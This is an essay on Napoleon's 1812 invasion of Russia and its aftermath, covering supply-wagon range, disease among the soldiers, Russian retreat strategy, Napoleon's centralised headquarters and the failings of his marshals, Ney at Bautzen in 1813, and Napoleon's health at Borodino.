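### From the Niemen to Moscow

Napoleon wanted a decisive battle near the frontier within weeks. The Russians had two main armies there, one under the minister of war, Mikhail Barclay de Tolly, and a smaller one under Prince Bagration. Napoleon planned to drive between them and beat them one at a time. He crossed the Niemen on 24 June, but Barclay had left Vilnius by the time he arrived. Napoleon told his brother Jérôme to pin Bagration down while Davout cut off the retreat, but Jérôme advanced too slowly and Bagration escaped. The two Russian armies joined at Smolensk in early August. Napoleon attacked the city on 16 August and held its burning ruins two days later, but the Russians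 were retreating again.

All this time his army was shrinking. The table follows the central force, which he led towards Moscow himself.

| Date and place | Men |
|---|---|
| 24 June, the Niemen | 301,000 |
| 15 August, near Smolensk | 182,000 |
| 7 September, Borodino | about 130,000 |
| 14 September, Moscow | about 90,000 |
| 19 October, leaving Moscow | about 100,000 |
| Mid-November, Smolensk | 40,000–50,000 |
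| Early December, Vilnius | about 25,000 |

The figures up to Moscow come from Clausewitz. Those for the retreat are rougher, because some counts leave out the thousands of stragglers who no longer carried weapons. Reinforcements and recovered men explain the small rise at Moscow, and other corps joined the column before it reached Vilnius.

By Clausewitz's count, Napoleon's army was missing about 105,500 men by 15 August, besides the 13,500 he had detached. Fighting accounted for 10,000 at most, so sickness and straggling had removed some 95,000 men, almost a third of the force, in 52 days of summer. By Moscow, before the first hard frost, the army had lost about 198,000 men, about two thirds of its strength. Battle casualties, including those at Smolensk and Borodino, account for perhaps 60,000 of these, so most of the losses had other causes.

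According to Caldwell's *Harsh Climates, Poor Transportation, and Irregular Warfare* (2014), Marshal Murat's cavalry set a fast pace in suffocating heat, and then torrential rain brought the temperature down. Men and horses were dying of hunger and illness by the first week of July. The few crops in the fields would not ripen until August, and the peasants often had only enough food for themselves. Caldwell counts a third of the men as dead by Vitebsk, after 300 miles of marching, but that is probably too many, since some of the missing were in hospital or searching the countryside for food.

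Kutuzov replaced Barclay in late August. He too preferred to retreat while Napoleon's army wasted away, as the Hoover Institution explains, but he could hardly give up Moscow without a battle. He took up a position at Borodino, about 110 kilometres west of the city. Estimates of the size of his army range from little more than 100,000 to about 160,000, partly because some include militia and Cossacks.

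The French attacked at about six in the morning on 7 September. The flèches on the Russian left changed hands several times before the French secured them around midday, and Bagration was mortally wounded there. Russian cavalry then crossed the river and threatened the French left, which delayed the main assault on the central redoubt by about two hours. The French took the redoubt in mid-afternoon, and the Russians fell back to the next ridge and held it. Napoleon, who was unwell, kept the Guard in reserve. Kutuzov withdrew during the night. The French had lost 30,000 to 35,000 men and the Russians probably 40,000 to 45,000. But Kutuzov was retreating towards his recruits and depots, while Napoleon was moving farther from his own.

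### How far a wagon could carry food

Napoleon had expected supply to be difficult. In the winter of 1806–1807 his army had nearly starved in Poland and East Prussia, where mud, corrupt contractors and a 540-mile supply line from Mainz kept food and coats from reaching the troops. He replaced the contractors with a military transport service in March 1807. *Supplying War*, a history of military logistics, reports that he expanded it to 26 battalions for the invasion of Russia (van Creveld, 2004). He also ordered enough stores at Danzig to feed 400,000 men and 50,000 horses for 50 days. Barges were to bring food forward, but the river up to Vilnius proved too shallow for them (The Other Side of History, 2025). Beyond that point nearly everything had to go by road.

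A supply wagon's range depends on how much its own horses eat. Davie (2021), in *The Economics and Logistics of Horse-drawn Armies*, gives a horse's dry feed as 10 kg a day and the load of a British army bread wagon of the 1790s as 1,200 kg. Suppose that four horses pull such a wagon 25 kilometres a day, and that they eat only what it carries. The amount they can deliver is

delivered load = 1,200 − 2 × 4 × 10 × (distance ÷ 25).

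The factor of two accounts for what the team eats on the way back. On a trip of 375 kilometres each way, the horses eat the whole load. Napoleon's largest wagons carried about 1,500 kg, which would extend the limit to about 470 kilometres, roughly the distance from the Niemen to Vitebsk. Moscow was about 950 kilometres from the Niemen. Even without a return trip, the horses would eat the 1,200 kg load in 750 kilometres.

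As the distance grows, a convoy delivers less on each trip and makes fewer trips, so it becomes useless well before it reaches its limit. The last column of the next table shows how many wagons would have to be on the road at all times to give each of 100,000 men Davie's ration of 2 kg a day.

| Distance from the depot | Round trip | Food delivered per trip | Wagons for 100,000 men |
|---|---|---|---|
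| 100 km | 8 days | 880 kg | 1,800 |
| 200 km | 16 days | 560 kg | 5,700 |
| 300 km | 24 days | 240 kg | 20,000 |
| 375 km | 30 days | nothing | no number is enough |

The trade website We Are The Practitioners puts the planned supply train at 6,000 wagons. The table overstates what the wagons could supply because it leaves out the drivers' food, rest days and broken axles. It also assumes that the teams never grazed. Grass by the road would extend their range, but grazing takes time and the first convoys leave little for the next.

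The wagons in the table also carry no fodder for the army's own horses. Clausewitz reckoned that a horse's ration weighed about ten times a man's, and that horses weakened from poor feeding much sooner than men did. Davie estimates that a corps of 30,000 men with the proportion of horses that Napoleon took to Russia, one for every four men, needed 210 tonnes of supplies a day, of which 150 were fodder. No wagon train could carry that much over a long distance. Napoleon therefore waited to invade until late June, when the horses could live on grass, but the delay used up weeks of the good season.

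The army had to find most of its food locally, as it had in Germany in 1805. Davie uses a rule from Georg Kankrin, who helped supply the Russian army in these wars, that a corps of 30,000 could live off its surroundings for a day or two if the country had more than 35 inhabitants per square kilometre. In 1820 Germany had 35 and Russia 14. A corps in Russia would have to spread over two and a half times the area to find as many households to feed it, but Napoleon was trying to keep his corps close together for a battle. This largely answers van Creveld's question of why Napoleon succeeded in 1805 and failed in 1812.

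### The retreat, and what the soldiers died of

Napoleon stayed in Moscow for five weeks. Fires destroyed most of the city within days of his arrival. His men found some food there, but according to Caldwell, about 20,000 horses died that month, some from starvation and some because Murat's hungry men killed them for food.

Napoleon left Moscow on 19 October and tried to return by a more southerly road, through country that the armies had not stripped. His troops took Maloyaroslavets on 24 October, but Kutuzov's army still blocked the road beyond it. Napoleon decided not to force his way through and turned back to the road he had come by, where there was nothing left to eat. Severe cold set in early in November. At Smolensk the starving troops looted the depots. More than 45,000 horses died within a few weeks from hauling loads through snow without fodder.

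In late November three Russian armies were closing in on Napoleon at the river Berezina, and one of them held the only bridge, at Borisov. He feinted to the south, drew the Russian defenders away, and got his remaining fighting troops across on two improvised bridges, while thousands of stragglers stayed behind. His skill saved the core of the army from capture, but the survivors still lacked food and met the worst cold of the campaign on the way to Vilnius.

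In 2001 builders in Vilnius uncovered a mass grave of Napoleon's soldiers. In *Evidence for Louse-Transmitted Diseases in Soldiers of Napoleon's Grand Army in Vilnius* (2006), Raoult, Dutour and colleagues estimated that it held 2,000 to 3,000 bodies, and cited an estimate that only 3,000 of the 25,000 soldiers who reached the city survived. Historians had long suspected typhus, which body lice spread, so the team tested the teeth of 35 soldiers for the DNA of louse-borne bacteria. They found trench fever in seven and typhus in three others. They also recovered pieces of five lice from the soil, and three of the lice contained DNA of the trench fever bacterium.

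In 2025, Barbieri and colleagues examined teeth from 13 other soldiers with a different method. Raoult's team had copied chosen stretches of DNA from suspected bacteria, whereas the new team sequenced whatever DNA was in the teeth and compared it with that of 185 species that cause disease. Four men had paratyphoid fever, which spreads through contaminated food and water. One had louse-borne relapsing fever, and one of the men with paratyphoid may have had it too. Barbieri's team found neither typhus nor trench fever.

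The new results do not refute the old ones. If three men in 35 carried typhus, a sample of 13 would miss it about 31 per cent of the time even with a perfect test, and Barbieri and colleagues say their method is less sensitive to traces of a particular bacterium than the earlier one. The chance of missing both diseases with a perfect test is only about 1 per cent, so either the difference in sensitivity matters or some of the earlier detections were wrong. The fragments reported in 2006 were unusually long for old DNA, and Barbieri and colleagues advise some caution about them.

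Neither sample can show how many men each disease killed. The 2025 team chose soldiers who had probably died of infection, but a man can carry trench fever or relapsing fever and die of cold. All the teeth came from men who had survived until December, so they aren't direct evidence of what caused the much larger losses of July and August. For those months historians depend on army doctors such as J. R. L. de Kirckhoff, who recorded typhus, dysentery and pneumonia, though doctors could not reliably tell typhus from paratyphoid by the symptoms. Kirckhoff blamed the diarrhoea in Lithuania partly on the barrels of salted beets that thirsty soldiers found in almost every house. An army that had outrun its food supply was bound to suffer hunger, exhaustion and infection, and each made the others worse.

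### Was the Russian retreat a plan?

Distance harmed Napoleon so much only because the Russians kept retreating. If their smaller army had fought near Vilnius in July, he might have had the short war he had prepared for.

The historian Dominic Lieven argues in *Russia Against Napoleon* (2009) that Alexander and Barclay decided well before the invasion to retreat. According to Salon's 2010 summary of his evidence, Russian agents in Paris reported in 1810 and 1811 that Napoleon wanted a quick, decisive victory, so Alexander and Barclay planned a defensive war of at least two years that would stretch his supply lines. Alexander also told the King of Prussia that he would follow the system with which Wellington had worn down the French in Portugal. According to HistoryNet, the plan was to counterattack once the invaders were weak.

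This strategy was unpopular in Russia. Kirk Center's *Russia Against Napoleon* describes how Russian generals, trained to attack, opposed Alexander and Barclay. Barclay was willing to give up even Moscow because he had "to save the empire and Europe and not to protect towns and provinces". Alexander warned him that such remarks could hurt morale.

The older view is that the Russians improvised. Clausewitz, who was with their army, thought that the wisest strategist could not have designed a better campaign than the one they carried out unintentionally. Their official plan was for Barclay to make a stand in a fortified camp at Drissa, on the river Dvina, while Bagration attacked the French from the side. Clausewitz inspected the camp and thought it was a trap, and the army abandoned it in July after a few days. Barclay then planned to fight at Vitebsk, but changed his mind when he learned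 that Bagration could not join him. In August he briefly advanced from Smolensk under pressure from his generals.

Lieven had access to letters and intelligence reports that a foreign staff officer in 1812 would not have seen. The London Review of Books' *Russia against Napoleon* notes that western historians had relied mainly on French documents, which led them to stress Napoleon's mistakes and the winter. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Alexander and Barclay had decided to avoid an early decisive battle and let the French exhaust themselves, but had not settled how far to retreat, and events repeatedly forced them to go farther. Improvisation explains the route but not why Alexander refused to negotiate once Napoleon was in Moscow, when many at his court wanted peace. Napoleon sent several messages, and Alexander answered none.

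### Could a better plan have won?

Clausewitz defends Napoleon's plan in book VIII, chapter 9 of *On War*. He argues that Russia was too large to occupy, so Napoleon could only hope to break its government's will by beating the army and taking Moscow. The same method had brought Austria to terms in 1805 and 1809 and Alexander in 1807. In Clausewitz's view, the campaign failed because this time the government stood firm and the people stayed loyal. He accepts that Napoleon may have been wrong to start the war, but thinks no other plan offered a better chance once he had.

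In *Campaign of 1812 in Russia*, Clausewitz faults Napoleon's execution. He argues that Napoleon reached Moscow with 90,000 men but could have had 200,000 if he had taken better care of them and attacked less bluntly. He is not sure that even 200,000 would have forced Alexander to make peace. An army that size would also have needed twice as much food, in a burnt city far beyond the reach of its supply wagons.

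Napoleon's main alternative, which he considered, was to stop at Smolensk for the winter. He would have kept more of his army, but Smolensk was about 600 kilometres from the Niemen, also beyond wagon range by the figures above, and the Russians would have used the winter to raise more troops. A long absence from Paris was also dangerous. In October 1812 the French general Malet announced that Napoleon was dead and came close to seizing control of the city. A smaller invading army would have been easier to feed, but the Russians would have had less reason to retreat from it and a better chance of beating it.

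Better planning would still have saved many lives. Caulaincourt, who managed the emperor's stables, had the household horses shod for ice and lost few of them, while most of the army's horses had smooth shoes and fell on the frozen roads. Better subordinates might have helped more. If Jérôme had held Bagration in July, Napoleon could have destroyed one of the two Russian armies near the frontier, which was probably his best chance of a short war.

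Even then Alexander could have refused to make peace. Caulaincourt, ambassador to Russia until 1811, said he had warned Napoleon that the tsar would retreat to Kamchatka, on the Pacific, rather than sign away territory. Napoleon did not believe him. Friction explains most of the army's destruction, and a commander who overcame it might have brought home a beaten but usable force. But to win, Napoleon needed Alexander to give in, and neither better supply nor better generalship could guarantee that, so the surest way to avoid defeat was to stay out of Russia.

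### The horses

Napoleon replaced the men he had lost in Russia surprisingly fast. Leggiere says that he planned to have 656,000 men under arms by June 1813, and he had almost 200,000 in Germany by the end of April. He could not replace the 180,000 lost horses as quickly, because a cavalry horse takes several years to grow up and then needs training, while a conscript can learn to load a musket in weeks. Sked's *Austria, Prussia and the Wars of Liberation, 1813-1814* quotes Lieven's finding that 17,000 of Napoleon's cavalrymen still had no horses in May.

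Cavalry scouted before a battle and pursued the enemy after it. At Lützen, on 2 May 1813, the Russians and Prussians surprised one of Napoleon's corps, but he recovered and began to surround them. Leggiere thinks Napoleon came within hours of ending the war. The allies got away at nightfall, and he didn't have enough cavalry to turn their retreat into a rout. He lost about 22,000 men, compared with about 11,400 for the allies.

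At Bautzen, on 20–21 May, Napoleon brought 144,000 men against 96,000. According to Sked, the allies had three times as much cavalry as he did. Marshal Ney took a wrong turn and left the allies' line of retreat open, and Napoleon again had too few horsemen to pursue them. On the second day alone he lost 22,500 men, while the allies lost 10,850.

On 4 June 1813 Napoleon agreed to an armistice, partly because he wanted time to find horses. Leggiere and Lieven both consider the shortage of cavalry one of his main reasons, though he had others, including 90,000 men on the sick list. The truce lasted until the middle of August, by which time Austria had joined his enemies.

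## Command through one mind and the quality of the marshals

Napoleon pursued the allies after Bautzen with too little cavalry to destroy them, but he had planned the battle so that no pursuit would be necessary. Marshal Ney was to get behind the allied army and cut off its retreat while Napoleon attacked from the front. Ney turned the wrong way, out of Napoleon's sight, and the allies escaped before anyone could correct him. Most of Napoleon's manoeuvres carried the same risk, because they depended on orders arriving in time and on the men who received them understanding their purpose.

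### Imperial Headquarters

Napoleon thought divided command was worse than bad command. In May 1796 the French government wanted him to share the Army of Italy with General Kellermann, and he answered, in a letter that Riley quotes, that "one bad General is better than two good ones". As emperor he had a headquarters designed to serve a single decision-maker. Durham (2009), in *The Command and Control of the Grand Armee*, relies largely on Martin van Creveld's *Command in War* to describe its three parts, each of which answered to Napoleon separately:

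- The Maison, or household, had about 800 people in 1806. Most were grooms, valets, cooks and bodyguards, but it also included Napoleon's personal aides and a small cabinet with an intelligence office, a map office and secretaries.
- The General Staff, under Marshal Berthier, turned Napoleon's decisions into written orders and kept the army's records.
- A separate headquarters handled the army's administration.

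A publisher's text on the website of the Fondation Napoléon, a French historical foundation, puts Napoleon's whole headquarters at about 1,500 officers and men. Very few of them helped to decide anything. Odeleben described the cabinet as an eyewitness in *A circumstantial narrative of the campaign in Saxony, in the year 1813*, first published in 1816 and quoted by Weapons and Warfare. The best available map lay on a large table, with about thirty candles around it at night and coloured pins marking the French and enemy corps. Secretaries sat at small tables in the corners while Napoleon paced up and down, dictating faster than they could write. Odeleben was astonished that so few people could handle so much business.

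On campaign the work followed a nightly routine:

1. The corps commanders sent in reports on their own positions and what they knew of the enemy.
2. Napoleon usually went to bed at about seven in the evening and got up around midnight, when Berthier's staff had received and sorted the reports.
3. He compared them with his map and with notebooks that listed the strength of his units, and then dictated the day's marching orders.
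4. Berthier's staff copied the orders, Napoleon approved them, and couriers left at about three in the morning. An order normally went by several riders on different roads, and each had to bring back a receipt.

This timetable suited the corps system. A rider who left at three and covered 8 to 10 kilometres an hour could reach a corps 25 or 30 kilometres away by six, before it had marched far. Corps could support one another at roughly the same distance. Within this radius Napoleon could act each morning on what his generals had learned the evening before.

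Napoleon did not fully trust his corps commanders' reports, because a commander might leave out his men's low spirits or make his own position look better than it was. He therefore sent his aides to look for themselves, a practice van Creveld calls the "directed telescope". Griffin (1985) gives two examples in *The Directed Telescope*. Napoleon told General Bertrand to check the preparations for a river crossing at Worms and find out whether a surprise attack could take the fortress of Hanau. He sent another aide, Lebrun, to Marshal Oudinot's corps to report on its infantry, guns, magazines and hospitals, on the rumours going round, and on Oudinot himself. The aides let Napoleon examine one part of the army closely, but he had only a handful of them and had to guess where to send them.

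Berthier, Napoleon's chief of staff, was an excellent organiser and was not supposed to be anything more. In 1806 Napoleon told him to follow his orders strictly because "I alone know what I have to do". Berthier said that he was nothing in the army and only received the marshals' reports and signed the emperor's orders. He had so little share in the planning that he could not easily take over if Napoleon was far away.

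### Orders that arrived too late

Berthier had to take command in April 1809, when Austria was about to attack in Bavaria and Napoleon was still in Paris. On 10 April Napoleon sent him a message by semaphore telegraph, a chain of signal towers with movable arms, telling him to gather the army around Augsburg and Donauwörth if the Austrians moved before the 15th. In good weather, by Durham's figures, the telegraph could send one sign the 150 miles from Paris to Lille in five minutes. Bad weather delayed this message, and by the usual account a letter Napoleon wrote later that day reached Berthier first. By then the Austrians had already crossed the frontier. Without the earlier message, the letter seemed to mean that Marshal Davout's corps should stay at Regensburg, more than 100 kilometres from the troops at Augsburg.

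Weapons and Warfare calls Berthier's state that week "abject panic". Napoleon arrived on the 17th, pulled the army together and drove Archduke Charles back across the Danube within a week. The late message caused the danger, but a deputy with more practice making decisions might have seen that Davout was exposed and moved him without waiting for orders.

The usual problem was how long couriers took to arrive. In early July 1812 Napoleon was at Vilnius and Jérôme was around Grodno, about 160 kilometres away, trying to pin down Bagration. If Jérôme reported Bagration's position at six on a Monday evening, and a rider with fresh horses averaged 8 kilometres an hour day and night, the report would reach Napoleon at two on Tuesday afternoon. If Napoleon and his staff took four hours to read it, decide and write a reply, Jérôme would have his orders at two on Wednesday afternoon. They would be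 based on information 44 hours old, and Bagration, marching 25 kilometres a day, would by then be about 46 kilometres from where Jérôme had seen him.

The general formula is

delay = 2 × (distance ÷ rider's speed) + time spent at headquarters.

The last column of the table shows how far the enemy would march if headquarters took no time at all.

| Distance from Napoleon | Delay | Enemy's march in that time | The same with an instant answer |
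|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 9 hours | 9 km | 5 km |
| 50 km | 17 hours | 17 km | 13 km |
| 160 km (Vilnius to Grodno) | 44 hours | 46 km | 42 km |
| 540 km (Smolensk to the Riga front) | nearly 6 days | 145 km | 141 km |

At 20 kilometres, thinking and copying take up almost half the delay, so a quicker commander with a quicker staff would gain an advantage. At 540 kilometres they take four hours out of nearly six days, and a commander who could decide instantly would be almost as late as Napoleon was. Genius could not remove this limit, which is friction in Clausewitz's sense, because it was set by the speed of horses.

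A better mind could still make the delay less harmful. A general who knows that his order will be two days old when it arrives can explain its purpose and say what to do in several cases. Napoleon sometimes did this, as in his 1809 plan for Berthier, which gave one place to concentrate if the Austrians attacked early and another if they attacked late. But nobody can foresee every case, so at long range the result depended heavily on the judgment of the officer who received the order.

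### How much one man could follow

Napoleon was also limited by how much his own mind could attend to. In 1805 he directed seven corps and the cavalry against an Austrian army that stayed at Ulm for much of the campaign. In August 1813, according to *Napoleon and the Struggle for Germany*, he had eleven infantry corps, the Guard and five cavalry corps in Germany, most of them in three separate groups, and three allied armies to watch. He was also receiving reports from Spain and Italy and governing France. Durham repeats Gunther Rothenberg's finding that Napoleon's command system never changed while his force grew from 50,000 men to 400,000.

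Napoleon's letters give a rough idea of his workload. The Fondation Napoléon (2022) counts 40,500 in its fifteen-volume edition. According to the foundation's 2009 announcement, 13,922 of these date from 1784 to 1806, so about two thirds come from the last third of his career. If he wrote most of those before his abdication in 1814, he was sending about ten letters a day. In Bonaparte's *Correspondance générale* (2009), the letters of 1806 fill a volume of 1,488 pages, or 124 pages a month. Those from the second half of 1813 fill a later volume (2017) of 1,314 pages, or about 220 a month. However, both volumes include notes and indexes, and letters from the later years may simply have survived better.

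Napoleon could have left some of this work to others. In October 1812, while waiting in Moscow for an answer from Alexander, he signed a decree on the running of the Comédie-Française, the state theatre in Paris.

On a single battlefield, though, Napoleon could still keep up with events in 1813. In an excerpt from his memoirs on Electric Scotland, which appears to describe Lützen, Marshal Macdonald recalls that his corps received three orders in quick succession. Napoleon first sent him towards the river Elster, then farther to the right, then straight at the enemy's guns, and Macdonald arrived just as enemy cavalry was pushing in between him and Ney. Leggiere considers Napoleon's ability that day to bring units to the right place unrivalled. Napoleon could correct himself twice because the riders carrying his orders had only a short distance to go.

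The strain of commanding alone showed more where Napoleon was absent. In Spain he tried to direct the marshals from Paris, and he did not make Joseph commander-in-chief until March 1812. In Germany the allies planned their autumn 1813 campaign around the fact that he could lead only one army in person. Anyone who was both emperor and general would have had too much to do, but Napoleon added to the load by keeping so many decisions for himself.

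*Napoleon at Work* (Vachée, 1914) makes the best-known form of the criticism that Napoleon centralised command too much. Vachée, a French colonel who greatly admired Napoleon, wrote that Napoleon had only agents, no collaborators, and that his centralisation helped to ruin the system by suppressing initiative. But Vachée also warned against the opposite fault of command by conference. He thought a general staff that decides this way tends to reach a compromise that the commander adopts without enthusiasm, and that the troops notice. Napoleon's enemies had suffered from this for years and still did at Bautzen.

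### Ney at Bautzen

After Lützen, Napoleon sent Ney north to Torgau, on the Elbe, with an army that grew to 84,300 men, while he followed the allies east with 119,000. He hoped that a threat to Berlin would make the Prussians leave the Russians and march home, so he could beat them separately. Instead he found both armies together in a strong position behind the river Spree at Bautzen. He called in Ney to attack them from the north, but still meant to send part of Ney's force to Berlin. Leggiere says Ney mistakenly brought all of it.

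On 20 May Napoleon attacked the allied left and centre and pretended to turn the left flank. The feint fooled Tsar Alexander but not Wittgenstein, the allied commander. Alexander moved the few allied reserves to the wrong end of the line over Wittgenstein's objections, and Wittgenstein, tired of being ignored, took a nap under a tree.

By the next morning Ney was close to the weakened allied right. Napoleon ordered him to be at the village of Preititz, behind that flank, by eleven o'clock, and to send General Lauriston's corps round on his left to outflank the enemy. By most accounts Ney was within reach of Preititz by about ten and waited because he was early. One of his divisions then took the village, lost it to a Prussian counter-attack, and retook it only in the afternoon. At about three Ney could go south-east to the only road by which the allies could retreat, or south-west to the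 Kreckwitz heights, where Napoleon's troops were already fighting Blücher's Prussians from the other side. He attacked the heights, and the allies withdrew along the open road.

Leggiere thinks that if Ney had followed orders, the war could "quite conceivably" have ended with the tsar and the King of Prussia as prisoners. History of War's *Battle of Bautzen, 20-21 May 1813* claims only that Napoleon came close to a victory that would have knocked at least one opponent out of the war. The smaller claim is safer because the allies were stronger in cavalry and might have broken through Ney's men, and the two monarchs could have ridden away with an escort before the road closed. Austria is the better reason to think the stakes were high. Its envoy had told the allies that Emperor Francis would choose between war and neutrality by 1 June, and Francis would have had little reason to choose war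 if Napoleon had destroyed the Russian and Prussian army on 21 May.

Ney made the decision, and he had some excuse for it. Marching south-east would have taken him in front of Blücher's guns with his flank exposed, and the noise of battle was coming from the heights. But he had far more men than he needed to watch Blücher. His chief of staff, the Swiss military writer Antoine-Henri Jomini, later said he had urged Ney to leave the heights alone and march towards the church towers of Hochkirch, behind the allied army. If so, someone on Ney's staff had understood the purpose of the manoeuvre.

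The order deserves some of the blame. Napoleon named a village and an hour, and Ney could follow both instructions exactly without closing the road. The part about turning the enemy concerned Lauriston. Had Napoleon written that everything depended on reaching the road, Ney would have found it harder to go wrong. The fault was Napoleon's own, but distance made it serious. Napoleon was on the far side of the allied position, and a rider had to go a long way round to reach Ney. He had redirected Macdonald twice at Lützen, but the battle at Bautzen was over before he could have redirected Ney.

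Napoleon's choice of Ney was the most avoidable of the errors, since he had known him for more than a decade. In January 1807 Ney had marched his corps towards Königsberg without permission and helped to bring on a winter campaign that nobody on the French side wanted. If Macdonald's memoirs are right, Ney had also assured Napoleon just before the attack at Lützen that he had seen nothing unusual on the Elster. The attack then hit Ney's own corps, less than three weeks before Bautzen. Ney's task at Bautzen required him to ignore the enemy in front of him, though he was superb when fighting an enemy he could see.

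Napoleon still had reasons to choose Ney. He was senior enough for the other corps commanders to obey, and the troops admired him for leading the rearguard out of Russia. Davout had the best record of the marshals in such tasks, but Napoleon had sent him to the lower Elbe to recover Hamburg. Marshal Soult, who had led armies in Spain, was with Napoleon at Bautzen.

### What had happened to the marshals

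Napoleon's marshals were not old in 1813, although Leggiere writes that the Russian campaign had taken its toll on the "aging marshalate". In May, Ney and Soult were 44, Davout was 43 and Oudinot was 46. Schwarzenberg, who would lead the allied forces that autumn, was 42, while Blücher was 70 and still wanted to attack at every opportunity. Age by itself therefore explains little, though twenty years of campaigns may well have worn the marshals out.

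By 1813 Napoleon had lost some of his best marshals. Lannes died in May 1809, at 40, after a cannonball hit him at Aspern-Essling. Another cannonball killed Bessières, who commanded the Guard cavalry, the day before Lützen. Bernadotte had become Crown Prince of Sweden and was about to fight on the allied side. Masséna had not led an army since his retreat from Portugal. Officers below that rank had also suffered heavy casualties. According to Weapons and Warfare, 32 French generals and 1,121 other officers were killed or wounded at Wagram alone. Yet Leggiere counts the experienced majors and colonels of 1813 as one of the army's remaining strengths, so the shortage was worst among men fit to command armies.

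Wealth is another common explanation for the marshals' failures, but their individual records do not support it. Napoleon gave them titles and large incomes, often from land in conquered countries, and critics have argued ever since that rich men with palaces in Paris did not want to risk their lives in Saxony. But a marshal with an income from Germany or Poland also had a reason to fight, because he would lose that income if the French lost the war. Masséna was notorious for his greed and was one of the ablest marshals. Davout was among the richest, and he held Hamburg until after Napoleon had abdicated.

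The way Napoleon chose and rewarded his marshals probably did more harm. Durham reports Rothenberg's view that the only quality they all shared was conspicuous bravery. CHACR's *Coup d'Oeil or Coup d'AI?* (2024), a British Army research centre's collection of essays on generalship, notes that Lannes, Masséna and Berthier had all charged with Napoleon across the bridge at Lodi in 1796, and that he kept giving Ney important commands and honours despite repeatedly doubting his competence. Napoleon used the same rank for men who had to hold a corps together under fire for a day and men who had to run a campaign alone for a month. Courage was a sensible thing to reward for the first job, but much weaker evidence that a man could do the second.

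### Did Napoleon keep them dependent?

The marshals had little chance to learn independent command from Napoleon. He gave them their roads and destinations but seldom told them the whole plan. After Ney's unauthorised march in 1807, Berthier wrote to him that "the emperor needs neither advice nor plans of campaign" and that their duty was to obey. Ney deserved a rebuke, since his march had disrupted the whole army's winter quarters. But Berthier could also have explained the plan Ney had endangered, and instead he told him that no one knew the emperor's thoughts. Six years later, at Bautzen, Ney had to guess what Napoleon intended.

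The careers of the best marshals are evidence against the charge that Napoleon's system left them unable to command on their own, though some are stronger evidence than others. Masséna had won at Zurich in 1799, before Napoleon ruled France, so his career shows only that a general could serve under Napoleon without losing the ability to command. Davout's is stronger evidence because he gained almost all his experience of high command under Napoleon. He beat the main Prussian army at Auerstedt without Napoleon's help. In April 1809 he fought his way out of an exposed position at Regensburg, then held much of Archduke Charles's army at Eckmühl until Napoleon arrived. Lannes also improved under Napoleon, who said on St Helena that he had found him a pygmy and lost him a giant.

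Suchet learned independent command by exercising it. He had been a capable divisional general under Lannes, then governed Aragon largely on his own, and in January 1812 he took Valencia and captured General Blake's army there. Gouvion Saint-Cyr also did well when he had the chance. In August 1812 he took over from the wounded Oudinot at Polotsk, on the northern flank of the invasion of Russia. Oudinot had been about to retreat, but Saint-Cyr attacked the next day with the same troops and won. Napoleon did sometimes reward judgment, and he made Saint-Cyr a marshal within weeks.

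These cases suggest that Napoleon's system did not destroy talent for independent command, but did little to produce it or to show him who had it. He discovered Saint-Cyr's ability because Oudinot was wounded and Saint-Cyr took command. Freedom from Napoleon's supervision did not always help, either. Masséna had a large army and was far from Paris when he failed in Portugal, and Soult used his independence in Andalusia mostly for his own benefit. Macdonald had commanded an army alone in Italy in 1799 and lost to the Russians and Austrians.

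Early in his reign Napoleon needed few marshals who could command independently, because he could be present at the decisive point. By 1812 he needed at least four or five at once, and family loyalty influenced some of his choices. He gave the right wing of the invasion to Jérôme, who was 27 and had little experience of war. When Bagration began to escape, Napoleon secretly authorised Davout to take command of Jérôme's troops once their forces met. Davout revealed the order in July, and Jérôme, insulted, left the army and went home to his kingdom of Westphalia. The pursuit lost several more days while the troops waited for a new commander. In the summer of 1813 Davout was at Hamburg and Suchet was in eastern Spain, while Napoleon entrusted the march on Berlin to Oudinot and, after Oudinot failed, to Ney.

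## Napoleon's health and energy after 1809

Napoleon's army depended on his decisions, and therefore on his health. General Foy, who led a division at Waterloo, wrote that in his later years Napoleon had grown fat, ate more, slept longer and rode less, though his mind was as vigorous as ever. Ropes, in *The Campaign of Waterloo* (1892), considers this one of the best descriptions of Napoleon. Foy died in 1825, so he wrote it within ten years of the battle. Hardly anyone disputes that Napoleon had slowed down physically by the age of 45.

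According to the decline thesis, illness or exhaustion clouded Napoleon's judgment at decisive moments and lost him campaigns. Philippe de Ségur, an officer at imperial headquarters in 1812, popularized the idea in his 1824 history of the Russian campaign. Gaspard Gourgaud, one of Napoleon's orderly officers in the same campaign, wrote a book to refute Ségur and wounded him in a duel. Later writers embellished the theme. Chateaubriand, who was not in Russia, wrote that Napoleon spent a whole day lying down before crossing the Niemen, feeling something retreat from him.

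*The Decline and Fall of Napoleon* (1895), by the British field marshal Wolseley, makes the boldest case that illness explains Napoleon's failures. Wolseley thinks a "mysterious malady" struck Napoleon on at least three critical occasions between 1812 and 1815, usually after great exertion. He describes a sudden lethargy, sometimes with acute pain, in which Napoleon lost the ability to decide quickly and almost left events to chance. This is hard to test because the main symptom is the failure the illness is supposed to explain. Wolseley also says that Napoleon and his circle hid the disease, so a lack of medical records would not count against it. A better test is to ask, for particular days, who saw him ill, when they wrote it down and what he would otherwise have done.

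### The fever at Borodino

Borodino is the best-documented case. According to 1812now's *September 6 1812* (2012), Napoleon was ill from 5 to 7 September 1812 with a cold that brought on dysuria (painful, difficult urination). He coughed, shivered and had trouble breathing, his legs were swollen, and he passed urine only in drops, thick with sediment. The popular historian Eric Niderost credits observations of this kind to Mestivier, Napoleon's doctor. Ségur adds a wearying fever that overcame Napoleon during the battle. Ségur was there, but he wrote twelve years later, in a book that Ropes calls "essentially a romance".

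The illness is supposed to explain why Napoleon refused to send in the Imperial Guard. By about three in the afternoon the Russians were close to collapse, according to 1812now's *September 7 1812* (2012), and Napoleon's generals pressed him to use the Guard to finish them. He refused, which 1812now calls "uncharacteristic caution". He had spent most of the day in a chair on a slope instead of riding along the line.

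Holding back the Guard at Borodino was not so uncharacteristic of Napoleon. At Jena in 1806, in good health and winning, he had also kept the Guard's infantry out of the fight. His reason at Borodino was sensible. He did not want the Guard "blown up", according to the medical-humanities journal Hektoen International. He was some 900 kilometres beyond the Niemen, most of his other troops were exhausted, and he might have had to fight again before Moscow. Clausewitz, who was with the Russian army that day, thought Napoleon settled for half a victory because he could not risk the losses a complete one would require. In November the Guard was still strong enough to help clear the road at Krasny when Kutuzov tried to cut off the retreat.

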